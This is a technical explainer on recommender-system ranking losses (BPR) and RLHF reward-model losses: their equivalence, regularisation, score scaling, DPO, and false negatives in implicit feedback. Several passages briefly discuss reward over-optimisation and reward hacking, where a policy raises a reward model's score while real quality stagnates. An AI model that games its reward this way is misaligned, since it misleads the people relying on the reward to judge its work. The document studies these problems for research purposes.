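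The researchers also applied BPR to a nearest-neighbour model, in which an item's score is the sum of its similarities to the items the user has already chosen. Such models traditionally calculated similarity with a fixed formula, for instance from how many users chose both items, but BPR learns the similarities from the triples.

### The original experiments

Rendle and colleagues tested both models on two data sets. One came from the online shop Rossmann and contained 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers. The other was a sample of ratings from the DVD rental service Netflix, with 10,000 users, 5,000 films and 565,738 ratings. They deleted the star values and kept only which films each user had rated, so the task was to predict which films people would rate, whether or not they liked them.

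For each user, they removed one random item from the history, trained on the rest, and measured how often the removed item scored above the items the user had never chosen. They repeated this ten times with new random splits. The baselines included the same matrix factorisation fitted in two other ways, by plain least squares and by least squares with an L2 penalty and weights that can make the 0 labels count less. The baselines also included a nearest-neighbour model with a fixed similarity formula and a ranking of items by popularity.

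The two models trained with BPR had the highest AUC on both data sets. The plain least-squares fit got worse as the number of features grew from 8 to 128, which is a sign of overfitting. The weighted version kept improving, but on Netflix it needed 128 features to roughly match BPR with 8. All three methods used the same scoring formula, so the difference came from how they fitted it.

The researchers also calculated an upper bound on the AUC of any method that gives all users the same ranking. On Netflix, the bound was 0.8801, and ranking films by their popularity in the test data achieved 0.8794. A single list for everybody can therefore order about 88% of the pairs correctly, which makes it a far more demanding baseline than random guessing (0.5). Even the simple nearest-neighbour model exceeded the bound by a wide margin, so personalising the rankings clearly helped.

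The comparison between losses calls for more caution because it used AUC, the measure most favourable to BPR. AUC is almost exactly what BPR optimises, whereas its competitors optimise other objectives.

### What later studies found

Fifteen years later, Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) repeated the Netflix experiment in *Revisiting BPR*, on a sample of nearly the same size. Their own implementation of BPR and two public ones came close to the results of the original researchers' software. Several other widely used implementations did clearly worse, which matters because papers on new recommenders often use BPR as a baseline.

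They then tuned BPR carefully and compared it with stronger competitors on larger data sets. EASE is a simple linear model based on item similarities, and Mult-VAE is a neural network. RecBole is a popular software library with its own version of BPR. The table shows NDCG over the top 100 recommendations. For the two right-hand columns, the researchers trained on earlier behaviour and tested on later behaviour, which is closer to how a recommender works in practice.

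| Method | MovieLens (films) | Million Song | MovieLens, by date | Yelp (businesses), by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.191 | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| EASE | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.170 | 0.053 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.416 | 0.297 | 0.172 | 0.047 |
| BPR, tuned | 0.401 | 0.329 | 0.173 | 0.061 |
| BPR in RecBole | 0.179 | 0.012 | 0.006 | under 0.001 |

Tuned BPR was competitive everywhere and significantly better than the other methods on Yelp, though its tiny lead on the dated MovieLens data was not significant. In every column, RecBole's version did worse than a list of the most popular items. Milogradskii and colleagues suspect the cause is its optimiser, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. But their own version reached 0.382 on MovieLens with Adam and the original sampling, so the optimiser is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

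The tuned version also differs from the 2009 method in how it picks unobserved items. When training picks them uniformly from a large catalogue, the model already ranks most of them far below the item the customer bought, so p is close to 1 and the step changes almost nothing. Rendle describes a later remedy, adaptive sampling, which picks unobserved items more often if the model currently ranks them highly. This raised NDCG from 0.388 to 0.401 on MovieLens and from 0.313 to 0.329 on Million Song. On MovieLens it also cut training from about 350 passes to 85. Adaptive sampling gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list, so the model no longer optimises plain AUC.

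Some newer evidence suggests that comparing pairs is no better than predicting labels one at a time, and nothing above shows that it is. In *Comparing Recommendation Losses under Negative Sampling*, Di Teodoro, Siciliano and colleagues (2025) trained several recommenders with BPR and with a loss that labels each item separately, 1 for observed items and 0 for a sample of unobserved ones. On a smaller MovieLens data set, with a network that reads each user's history in order, the separate-label loss led to a higher final NDCG over the top 10 than BPR did. Their results differed less with a different network and one unobserved item per observed one.

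They also offer a theoretical reason, that the loss with separate labels gives the tightest bound on NDCG, but the experiments are better evidence. Their theorem shows only that this loss is the most likely to lie above the negative logarithm of NDCG. Under the theorem's conditions, it is also larger than the BPR loss, so it would lie above that quantity more often even if it didn't track NDCG more closely.

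Chen and Lin reached a similar conclusion about matrix factorisation. They re-examined a 2019 paper that had found a pairwise method consistently better than training on 0-and-1 labels. They concluded that the paper had used an unusual version of the label approach for comparison, and that its reported results probably came from the same data used for tuning. Against the standard version, the pairwise method had a lower NDCG over the top 10 on all three data sets: 32.07 against 32.19 on MovieLens, 3.16 against 3.49 on Amazon Books and 28.83 against 29.29 on Netflix (all multiplied by 100). Over the top 200, it had a higher NDCG on MovieLens and Netflix.

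That pairwise method used a squared error on score differences. Chen and Lin show that this is mathematically close to fitting labels, so their result does not directly count against the log-sigmoid. The result does weaken the original argument against labelling unbought items 0. That argument holds for a model that can fit every label exactly, but a matrix factorisation with a penalty and far fewer features than users or items cannot fit every label exactly.

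## When are the two losses the same, and where do they part?

When someone picks A over B as the single winner, the cross-entropy loss reduces to -log(sigmoid(d)), where d is A's score minus B's. BPR models the probability that user u prefers item i to item j as sigmoid(x(u, i) - x(u, j)), where x(u, i) is the model's score for user u and item i, and maximises the logarithm of that probability. With A as i and B as j, the negative of this logarithm is the same formula as the cross-entropy data term. The proof relies on each pair having one winner and on the sigmoid's input being a difference between two scores.

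The two losses are the same whichever output the record lists first. If B won and A comes first, cross-entropy gives -log(1 - sigmoid(d)). Since 1 - sigmoid(d) equals sigmoid(-d), and -d is B's score minus A's, this is -log(sigmoid(winner's score minus loser's score)), which is the Bayesian personalised ranking loss. The gradients are therefore also the same, so swapping one loss for the other in the middle of a training run would change nothing.

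BPR's criterion also has an L2 penalty. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) writes the criterion as a loss to minimise, the sum of -log(sigmoid(d)) over all triples plus λ||Θ||². Adding an L2 penalty to the summed cross-entropy gives the same expression. Christiano and colleagues did add one, but they also allowed for random answers, so their full loss is not quite BPR's. They set the penalty's strength without reference to a prior, by holding out about 37% of the data for each reward model and adjusting the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

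*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a general family that includes such losses. Each member adds a penalty, which may be zero, to a loss on the score difference in each comparison. Each score depends on an alternative and a background, which for a language model are a response and its prompt. In BPR, the background is the user. BPR scores therefore have an arbitrary zero point for each user, just as a reward model's scores do for each prompt.

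### What still differs

| | Cross-entropy for reward models | BPR |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A winner, or weights split between the two outputs | A winner only |
| Penalty on the parameters | Optional | Part of the criterion |
| Source of the pairs | Annotators look at both outputs and answer a question | Developers infer them from behaviour, and the user may never have seen the second item |
| Rankings | Usually one for everybody | One for each user |

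Of the differences between the two losses, only the labels affect the data term. The others are conventions in two research fields, and all have exceptions. For instance, *To Go Far, Go Together* fits its cross-entropy reward models one user at a time, so personal rankings don't require BPR.

Reward models can also learn from inferred preferences. *PrLM* (2025) trains one to measure how personalised an answer is, using 5,000 pairs that no person judged. In each pair, a language model wrote one answer from the user's question and profile and the other from the question alone, and the first is labelled the winner. This label assumes that the user would prefer the first answer, much as BPR assumes that Ann prefers her kettle to the lamp.

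In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) apply BPR's criterion to explicit comparisons. They compute a list of features for each user and each response from a network of which responses each user preferred and rejected. They then combine these features into a score, as in matrix factorisation, and train with a log-sigmoid loss plus an L2 penalty. They cite BPR only as an example of work on implicit feedback and never call their own loss BPR. In a second stage, they train a language model to score responses for a given user, using the log-sigmoid term alone.

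They tested this on 10,000 simulated users, in groups that each favoured a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With four groups and 16 comparisons per user, a single reward model for everybody predicted 56.2% of new choices correctly, and theirs predicted 62.6% (both built on the smaller of two language models). With two groups, the single model was right 74.5% of the time when the groups agreed and 49.9% when they disagreed. It could hardly have done better when they disagreed, because one score per response can only match one group's preference. Both reward models used the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so allowing for more than one ranking mattered here even with the same formula. However, the disagreement was built into the simulation.

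Personal rankings are harder to apply to language models than to shops, because a shop sells each product in a fixed catalogue many times, while nearly every response is new. *LoRe* (2025) describes this enormous space of prompts and responses as the main challenge. It takes a trained reward model and replaces the single number it outputs with several, which serve as the response's features. Each user then needs only a short list of weights on these features, which can be estimated from a handful of comparisons.

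### Ten people, one pair

The treatment of labels can be studied with a single number to fit. Suppose ten people compare the same two answers, and seven prefer A while three prefer B. The only parameter is d, and the penalty is 0.1d², which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a variance of 5. If p is sigmoid(d), the slope of the total loss is

10p - 7 + 0.2d.

Without the penalty, the slope is zero when p = 0.7, which gives d = log(7/3), or 0.847. With the penalty, the slope is zero at d = 0.775, where p is 0.685, slightly closer to an even chance.

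Suppose the developer records the majority's choice instead, so all ten labels are A. The 7 in the slope becomes a 10. Without the penalty, the slope 10p - 10 is negative for every d, so training pushes the scores apart without limit. With the penalty, d settles at 2.82, where p is 0.944.

| What the developer records | d and p without penalty | d and p with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ten records, seven for A and three for B | 0.847 (0.700) | 0.775 (0.685) |
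| One soft label of 0.7, counted ten times | 0.847 (0.700) | 0.775 (0.685) |
| One soft label of 0.7, counted once | 0.847 (0.700) | 0.449 (0.610) |
| Ten records, all for A | no limit (towards 1) | 2.82 (0.944) |
| One record for A | no limit (towards 1) | 1.18 (0.764) |

The same ten opinions and the same penalty thus give predictions ranging from 0.610 to 0.944. These numbers do not change if the developer calls the loss BPR instead of cross-entropy.

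Collecting more opinions widens the gap. If 100 people split 70 to 30, separate records give a prediction of 0.698, which is closer to the true share than before, while majority labels give 0.991. The larger sample makes it more certain which answer most people prefer, but the developer is treating that answer as if nearly everyone agreed with it.

Developers often keep only the winner of each pair because, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) explains, this makes the training data easy to optimise. A data set with one judgement per pair has no split vote to record. A reward model trained on it can learn about disagreement only from many similar pairs, and only if the labels still include the minority's picks.

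The soft label that counts once gives a different result because the data term contains one record instead of ten, while the penalty stays the same. Averaging the loss has the same effect. If a developer divides the data term by ten and leaves 0.1d² alone, the ten separate records also give d = 0.449. For BPR, Rendle and colleagues sum the loss over the triples, while *Debiased Pairwise Learning from Positive-Unlabeled Implicit Feedback* (Liu, Luo and Wang, 2023) averages it, so the same λ gives the penalty a different strength relative to the data in each paper.

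### Contradictory records

The BPR loss can be computed with the three votes for B included, but its derivation doesn't allow for them. The derivation assumes that each user has a true ranking in which they prefer exactly one of any two items. If all ten votes described one such ranking, it would have to place A above B and B above A, so their joint probability would be zero whatever the parameters. This conflict never arises in the data BPR was designed for, because every triple pairs an item the user chose with one they did not, and no item can be both.

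The contradictory records are not a problem if the probability is interpreted differently. BPR's derivation treats a user's ranking as fixed, so 0.7 is the model's confidence that the ranking puts A above B. Ten answers from the same customer would be no more informative than one. For reward models, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the probabilities as approximate shares of a population. The usual justification is a random utility model, in which each response has a hidden reward and every judgement adds fresh random noise to it. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of preferring A to B is exactly the sigmoid of A's reward minus B's. Each of the ten answers is then a separate random draw, so a few are expected to favour B.

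BPR's derivation can also hold if each of the ten people has their own ranking. There are then ten score differences, each with one record and its own penalty of, say, 0.1d². Seven of them settle at 1.18 and three at -1.18. This is the right description if the three people really do like B better, but not if they share the others' taste and misjudged. The developer can't tell which is true from the ten records alone, and would need to ask the same people again or look at their other choices.

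### The formula under other names

The formula is older than BPR. In 2005, Burges and colleagues published RankNet, a neural network for ranking search results. Its loss is the cross-entropy between a target probability and the sigmoid of a score difference, and the target may be 0.5 if two results should rank equally. RankNet's loss is therefore closer than BPR's to the reward-model loss, which can also use soft labels. Rendle and colleagues cite RankNet and note that BPR differs by learning a separate ranking for each user instead of one for everybody.

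Contrastive learning reaches the formula from another direction. Its InfoNCE loss asks a model to pick the true item out of a line-up that also contains N false ones, known as negatives:

loss = -log[e^(true item's score) / (sum of e^(score) over all N + 1 items)].

With one negative (N = 1), dividing the top and bottom of the InfoNCE fraction by the numerator gives -log[1 / (1 + e^(-d))], where d is the true item's score minus the negative's. This is the log-sigmoid loss that BPR uses. Liu and colleagues point this out and also call BPR identical to noise-contrastive estimation. Whether that is right depends on the version, because the original form of noise-contrastive estimation classifies each item separately as real or noise. With more than one negative, InfoNCE differs from BPR's pairwise loss. If the true item scores one point above a single negative, both losses are 0.313, but if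 it scores one point above each of nine negatives, the InfoNCE loss is 1.461.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the formula and changes what counts as a score. Under the usual RLHF objective, the best policy π satisfies

score of an answer = β log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)] + β log Z,

where π₀ is the starting model, β is the weight on drifting away from it, and Z is a total that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the last term cancels in the difference. What remains is

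d = β log[π(A) / π₀(A)] - β log[π(B) / π₀(B)].

DPO puts this d into -log(sigmoid(d)) and trains the policy directly. Rafailov (2023), who introduced the method, calls the result a "simple binary cross entropy objective". *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) calls DPO a special pattern of BPR. That paper uses language models to recommend items and includes the user's history in the prompt, so the ranking is personal even though the model has no user-specific parameters.

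Chen and colleagues make the comparison for a starting model that has no knowledge of recommendation and gives every item about the same probability. This condition affects what the trained model produces, but the formula holds without it because BPR allows any function of the user and the item as a score. Suppose the starting model is ten times as likely to write B as A, and β is 1. Fitting the 7 to 3 vote without a penalty gives d = 0.847, which multiplies the odds of A by 7/3. The trained model is still about 4.3 times as likely to write B, although A has the higher score.

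The policy also depends on β. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, a β of 1 gives a policy that writes A 70% of the time. With a β of 0.1, the odds in favour of A are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The labels and the fitted d are the same in both cases, so accurate soft labels alone don't ensure that the policy reflects the vote.

Reward-model papers use other names for the loss. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) calls it a binary ranking loss, *WorldPM* (2025) calls it the BT loss, and *PrLM* calls it a contrastive preference loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences, which is probably the most informative label for someone who knows statistics.

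### Same name, different formula

In research on recommender systems, "binary cross-entropy" usually refers to the loss that labels each item separately. *Understanding the Role of Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024) gives the formula as

-log(sigmoid(s₊)) - log(1 - sigmoid(s₋)),

where s₊ is the score of an observed item and s₋ the score of an unobserved one. If Ann's kettle scores 2 and the lamp 1, this loss is 1.440. Subtract 1.5 from both scores and it falls to 0.948, while the BPR loss remains 0.313. The separate labels fix the zero point, which comparisons leave open.

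Di Teodoro and colleagues found this kind of loss better than BPR. Their result is no reason to prefer the cross-entropy used for reward models over BPR, because both work on pairs.

The name BPR does not always refer to the same loss either. *Mixture-of-tastes Models for Representing Users with Diverse Interests* (2017) defines the BPR loss as 1 - sigmoid(d), with no logarithm. On the ten separate records, this comes to 7(1 - p) + 3p, or 7 - 4p. Minimising it maximises the average probability of the picks, the objective that Lambert warns against. With the penalty of 0.1d², it gives d = 2.04 and a prediction of 0.885, compared with 0.685 for the logarithmic version on the same data. The paper reports that a margin-based loss consistently did better than this one, but that is little evidence about BPR as Rendle and colleagues defined it.

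### Has anyone compared the two?

Reward-model papers rarely call their loss BPR. An exception is *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), which presents a framework for training AI agents to suit individual users. One part of its reward model's loss has "bpr" in its name and takes the form log(1 + e^(-d)), over triples of a user, a preferred item and another item. That part is half of one term in a seven-term loss, so the paper's results can't show how well BPR works alone.

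No published study appears to compare cross-entropy and BPR directly on a reward model. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) points out that new preference methods each report improvements, but it remains unclear which of them are the same loss rearranged. When each pair has one winner and the penalty is equal, cross-entropy and BPR are the same formula, so any gap in test results would come from random variation or a difference in the software. An informative experiment would keep the formula fixed and change another item in the table of differences, such as whether the pairs come from annotators or from clicks.

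## What stops the scores from growing without limit?

When the developer in the ten-person example recorded only the majority's choice and used no penalty, the score difference had no finite best value. The same happens across a whole data set if a reward model orders every training pair correctly, because multiplying all its scores by a number greater than one always lowers the loss.

If the winners in three pairs score 0.5, 1 and 2 points above the losers, the average loss is 0.305. Multiplying every score by 5 lowers it to 0.029, and multiplying the original scores by 10 lowers it to 0.002, without changing the ranking. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of scores minimises the loss. Statisticians call such data separable, and the same problem occurs in logistic regression.

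A single pair that the model ranks wrongly can stop the scores from growing without limit. Suppose that in a fourth pair the winner scores 0.5 points below the loser. Scaling up the scores now increases the loss on that pair, and the total loss over the four pairs is lowest when the multiplier is about 1.75.

Data is often separable when each pair is judged only once, because only similar pairs can then contradict each other, and a model with enough features can tell similar pairs apart. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a weighted sum of k features can usually fit almost 2k random two-way labels. A language model with 7 billion parameters typically passes 4,096 features to its last layer, so that layer alone could fit about 8,000 pairs even if coin flips had decided the winners. Developers usually train the earlier layers too, which raises the number much further.

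The growth slows as the score difference increases. For a single pair whose score difference d is a free parameter, plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 adds 1 - p to d at each step, which is close to e^(-d) once d is large. Reaching d = 5 takes about 150 steps, and reaching d = 10 takes about 22,000. Adam and its variants, which most developers use, reduce this slowing because they enlarge the steps when recent gradients have been small.

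### What large scores do to the policy

Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which of n answers scores highest, so it doesn't affect best-of-n selection. It does affect reinforcement learning, where the best policy depends on each score divided by β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Doubling the scores therefore has the same effect as halving β. With β at 1, a one-point gap multiplies the starting model's odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by 2.7, and a five-point gap multiplies them by 148.

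Rescaling the scores, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes this effect. It can't correct a gap that is too large relative to the others, which can happen when the model memorises an annotator's mistake.

Over-optimisation usually refers to a broader problem, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during reinforcement learning while the quality that people see stagnates or falls. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes this to distribution shift. The reward model learned from the starting model's answers, and the policy's answers look less and less like those. If no setting of the reward model's parameters matches human preferences exactly, the setting that best fits the starting model's answers is generally not the best one for the policy's new answers. Collecting more comparisons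 of the starting model's answers doesn't solve this. The penalty for drifting from the starting model helps by keeping the policy's answers close to those the reward model learned from.

Their own remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving a pair of answers more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting model to write them. This needs no new labels, and it did better than standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

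Limiting the scores is only part of preventing over-optimisation. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses "over-optimisation" to mean that preference probabilities converge to 1. It adds a KL penalty to the training objective and proves that, if the model's outputs for a pair are treated as free parameters, the loss has a single minimum at a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The paper calls this a theoretical guarantee against over-optimisation, which is too strong because a policy can still find answers that a reward model with moderate scores overrates.

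### The L2 penalty

The usual remedy is an L2 penalty, λ||Θ||², which corresponds to the zero-centred Gaussian prior used in BPR. The data term of the loss can't fall below zero, while the penalty grows without limit as the parameters grow. Beyond some size, larger parameters therefore add more to the penalty than they can remove from the data term, so the total loss has a minimum at finite parameter values.

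The strength of that prior can matter more than the data. Here is the fitted result for a single record in favour of A, with d as the only parameter:

| λ | d | Predicted probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.764 |
| 0.01 | 2.82 | 0.944 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 0.991 |

The annotator made the same choice in every row, so the differences in confidence come entirely from λ. Hardly anyone has beliefs about a neural network's parameters precise enough to choose between these values of λ.

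Christiano and colleagues instead adjusted λ to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. When a model memorises its training pairs, the training loss falls towards zero and the ratio rises, so a developer who follows this rule strengthens the penalty before the scores grow very large. A ratio below 1.1 suggests that the penalty is too strong and the model could learn more from its data.

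They probably held out 1/e of the data because of how they drew the training sets. For each reward model, they sampled as many triples as the database contained, at random with replacement, which leaves out about 1/e of the database.

Overfitting was a serious risk in the Atari experiments. The reward model processed about one label per ten time steps, and runs lasted 50 million time steps, so with 5,500 labels it used each one roughly 900 times. These experiments also used dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units at each update so that the network can't depend on particular combinations of them.

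They also ran a version without the L2 penalty, but it is weak evidence about what the penalty does. This version kept dropout, so it did not test training without regularisation. The published curves show the policy's performance, which depends on much besides the reward model's accuracy, and they do not mention this version when discussing the ablations.

Finer labels don't remove the need for a penalty. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies ordinal feedback, such as "slightly better" and "much better", with a model that learns both the scores and the thresholds between levels. It proves that the set of solutions is unbounded without regularisation, and adds an L2 penalty on the thresholds to restore a finite optimum. This should work well for pairs with intermediate labels, because their score differences have a threshold on either side. Pairs at the highest level have no threshold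 above them, so a sufficiently flexible model could presumably still push their scores apart.

### Pretrained networks

Ordinary weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero. Zero is a reasonable guess for the weights of a small network that starts from random values, like the two-layer networks that Christiano and colleagues used for robots. It is hard to defend for a reward model built on a language model, because the starting weights contain what the model learned about language. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), which trains one network both to write answers and to score them, argues that weight decay can be harmful here and contribute to the loss of earlier abilities.

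It limits divergence from the fine-tuned starting model instead. The simplest penalty of this kind is

λ||Θ - Θ₀||²,

where Θ₀ stands for the starting weights. The belief is now that a good judge of answers lies close to the model that training began with. This penalty also grows without limit, so it also ensures a finite minimum. The new layer that produces the score has no pretrained values, and for that layer a prior centred on zero still makes sense.

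Many developers get a similar effect without changing the penalty. They freeze the pretrained weights and train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights whose output is added to that of the frozen ones. An adapter usually adds nothing at first, so shrinking it towards zero pulls the network back towards its pretrained state.

Weight decay at its usual settings is too weak to matter much in a short run. In its common form, it multiplies every weight by 1 - αλ at each step, where α is the step size and λ is the decay coefficient. With α = 0.00002 and λ = 0.01, this shrinks the weights by only 0.04% over 2,000 steps.

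Freezing some layers is a much stronger measure. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for generated images on about 137,000 comparisons, and it converged quickly and then overfitted. They tried freezing different shares of the transformer layers, and freezing 70% gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs, 65.1%. On a separate set of images, two annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time. A model that matched every training label would therefore have learned many choices that another annotator would have reversed.

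### Stopping after one pass

The most common way to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert, is to train for only one epoch, a single pass through the data. During that pass, the model meets each pair for the first time, so the loss just before each update is a fair estimate of the loss on new data. From the second pass on, a falling loss may only show that the model remembers the pairs. (A ranking can undermine this, because its answers appear in several pairs, as the InstructGPT team discovered.)

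Early stopping makes almost the same assumption as a penalty centred on the starting weights, namely that good weights lie near them. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, stopping after T steps of size α acts much like such a penalty with strength proportional to 1/(αT). Training for longer or with larger steps therefore weakens the assumption.

The drawback is that the size of the scores then depends on the training schedule. Two developers with the same comparisons but different step sizes can get different gaps between the scores of the same two answers, and neither gap is more correct than the other. After training, developers can make a simple correction by multiplying all the scores by the number that minimises the loss on held-out pairs. The model will almost certainly order some of those pairs wrongly, so the best multiplier is finite, as in the example with four pairs. The correction makes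 the probabilities more realistic and leaves every ranking unchanged.

### Centring the scores

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a widely used training library, describes a penalty that looks as if it should limit the scores but doesn't. For each pair, it adds

c(s₁ + s₂)²

to the loss, where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores and c is a weight, with a recommended value of 0.01. Scores of 3 and 2 cost 0.25. Scores of 50 and -50 cost nothing, although the gap between them is a hundred points.

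The penalty pushes both scores in the same direction by the same amount, so it has no direct effect on their difference. It fixes the zero point, which the comparisons don't determine. Using it assumes that the two scores in a pair average zero for every prompt, whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible. The resulting scores therefore don't measure absolute quality, which matters to a developer who pools answers to many prompts.

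A cost on the squares of the two scores would limit the gap as well, because

s₁² + s₂² = ½(s₁ + s₂)² + ½(s₁ - s₂)².

Centring keeps only the first half of this expression. With a weight of 0.01 on the whole expression, the two scores in a single pair settle 3.36 apart if they can vary freely.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, apply the same idea to a whole batch, penalising the reward model when the scores in the batch don't sum to zero. They trace over-optimisation mainly to an excessive spread in the size of the network's internal representations. A score is the product of a representation and the last layer's weights, so it can grow even if a penalty keeps those weights small. They present the batch penalty as a way to restrain extreme scores, and it does penalise an extreme score that no other scores offset. But large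 positive and negative scores can cancel out, so the penalty sets no firm limit on the gap between scores.

### Adding a language-modelling loss

Another approach trains the reward model to keep predicting text while it learns to score. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* writes the combined loss as

ranking loss + γ × language-modelling loss on the preferred answer,

where γ sets the balance. The language-modelling loss is the negative log probability of the text, added up token by token. The belief behind it is that a network that can still write good answers has kept the knowledge it needs to recognise them.

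The language-modelling loss doesn't bound the scores either. The scores come from a separate final layer, so doubling that layer's weights doubles every score without changing the text predictions. The added loss may still help the model on new kinds of data. The paper first trained reward models on general preferences, then on pairs that ChatGPT generated by answering as a practitioner in a field such as business or literature. Adding the language-modelling loss in the second stage helped the models keep their accuracy on general preferences.

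More imitation does not always improve a reward model, though. The same paper also compared reward models built on LLaMA with ones built on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already trained to imitate GPT-3's answers. The Alpaca-based models did worse on every test set, perhaps because Alpaca had overfitted to those answers. An early model for checking solutions to school maths problems also used a combined loss, but Lambert notes that this did not remain the default for such models.

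### Ensembles

Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models, each trained on its own random draw from the comparisons. They first rescaled each model separately:

combined score = average over the models of (score - that model's mean) / that model's standard deviation.

The rescaling stops a model with inflated scores from dominating the average. The averaging relies on separately trained models making different mistakes, which partly cancel. This is doubtful for mistakes that come from the labels. If annotators favoured long answers, all three models will probably favour them too.

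The researchers also chose which pairs of clips to show the contractors next by picking those whose predicted winner varied most between the models. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Some developers score each answer with several reward models and use the lowest score instead of the average, in case one model overestimates. This works only if the models share a zero point. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others do, its score will hardly ever be the lowest, so it will have almost no effect on the result. Centring the scores fixes this. TRL's documentation credits the centring penalty to *Helping or Herding?*, a paper which reports that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

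### Training on paraphrases

A more direct way to discourage memorised quirks is to train on an assumption about language rather than about parameters. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should not change which answer is better, and their performance dropped substantially. It suggests that overfitting may explain part of the recent progress on standard benchmarks.

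*reWordBench* proposes training the reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On the harder chat questions of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, this cut the drop in performance by about half. It also helped with alterations other than paraphrasing. When the researchers used the reward models to improve a language model's outputs, those from the more robust model won up to 59% of comparisons against those from an ordinary one. This is a modest gain at best, since an even match would be 50%, but it shows up in the outputs as well as in the reward model's accuracy.

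### Default settings

As of August 2026, TRL's reward trainer uses no weight decay, dropout or centring by default. It makes three passes through the data, although the common advice is to make one. EasyDeL, another training library, switches centring on with a weight of 0.1, ten times TRL's recommended value, and an example in its documentation makes a single pass. One version of EasyDeL also applies a weight decay of 0.01, which has little effect over a short run.

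With TRL's defaults, the loss contains no term that limits the scores. The step size shrinks steadily to zero over the run, and the scores stop growing because training ends.

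## What goes wrong when preferences are inferred from behaviour?

BPR assumes that users prefer every item they chose to every item they did not, including items they have never heard of. Annotators who compare two outputs have at least seen both. If a user would have preferred an item they didn't choose, the pair has the wrong winner. An L2 penalty can keep scores small, but it can't correct that pair.

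Suppose a film service puts a mediocre thriller on Ben's home page, and he watches it. He would have loved a particular documentary, but the service has never shown it to him. BPR records the triple (Ben, thriller, documentary), so training raises the thriller's score and lowers the documentary's. The service is then even less likely to show him the documentary.

The documentary is a false negative, an unobserved item that the user would like. Unequal exposure contributed to the error, because Ben could only choose from what he saw. A film Ben has seen advertised and is saving for the weekend is also a false negative, although he knows about it. Popularity can add to the error. If the thriller was on everyone's home page, it is the preferred item in many users' triples, and its score rises even for people who don't like thrillers. These faults often occur together but need different corrections.

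### How false negatives limit the evidence

Suppose that a user really does prefer every chosen item to everything they dislike. Suppose also that 20% of the unobserved items are false negatives, and that the true order between one of these and a chosen item is a coin toss. For a random triple, the probability that the user prefers the chosen item is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The highest average preference probability that the data support has fallen from 1 to 0.9, which corresponds to a score difference of about 2.20. But every recorded triple lists the chosen item as preferred, so the BPR loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1. A prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 0.010 on the recorded triples. Its expected loss on the user's true preferences would be 0.470, higher than the 0.325 for a prediction of 0.9.

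Adaptive sampling can make this worse, because many of the unobserved items that a good model ranks highly are ones the user would like.

### Debiased pairwise learning

The correction that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023 estimates how often a chosen item would beat an item the user really dislikes. Let τ be the share of liked items among the unobserved ones. The average probability of beating an unobserved item is then a mixture:

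P(beats unobserved) = τ P(beats liked) + (1 - τ) P(beats disliked).

Rearranging gives

P(beats disliked) = [P(beats unobserved) - τ P(beats liked)] / (1 - τ).

The model can estimate the first probability on the right by comparing a chosen item with a few random unobserved items, and the second by comparing it with a few other items that the same user chose, typically three of each. The new loss is the negative logarithm of the corrected probability. In the example, that probability is (0.9 - 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1, which is the value before false negatives lowered it to 0.9.

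The order of the steps also matters, because the method averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose the chosen item beats two unobserved items with probability 0.95 each and a third, which may well be a false negative, with probability 0.05. With an average of three BPR losses, the gradient with respect to the score difference between the chosen item and the third has magnitude 0.317. With the corrected loss, using τ = 0.2 and a probability of 0.5 for beating liked items, the magnitude is 0.029, about a tenth as large.

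The corrected figure isn't always a probability, though. If the chosen item beats unobserved items with average probability 0.95, the formula gives 1.06 and the loss is negative. The loss therefore keeps falling as the average rises past 0.9. If the average falls below 0.1, the formula gives a negative number, which has no logarithm, so the software needs a safeguard.

Liu and colleagues held out a random 20% of the interactions in each data set and measured NDCG over the top 5 recommendations. With matrix factorisation, the correction raised NDCG from 0.414 to 0.464 on a MovieLens set of 100,000 ratings, from 0.414 to 0.441 on a set of a million, and from 0.159 to 0.165 on Yahoo's music ratings. Some of this gain probably comes from using several unobserved items at once, because InfoNCE, which does that without correcting for false negatives, reached 0.446, 0.421 and 0.164 on the same three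 sets. Training with the correction took slightly longer than with BPR.

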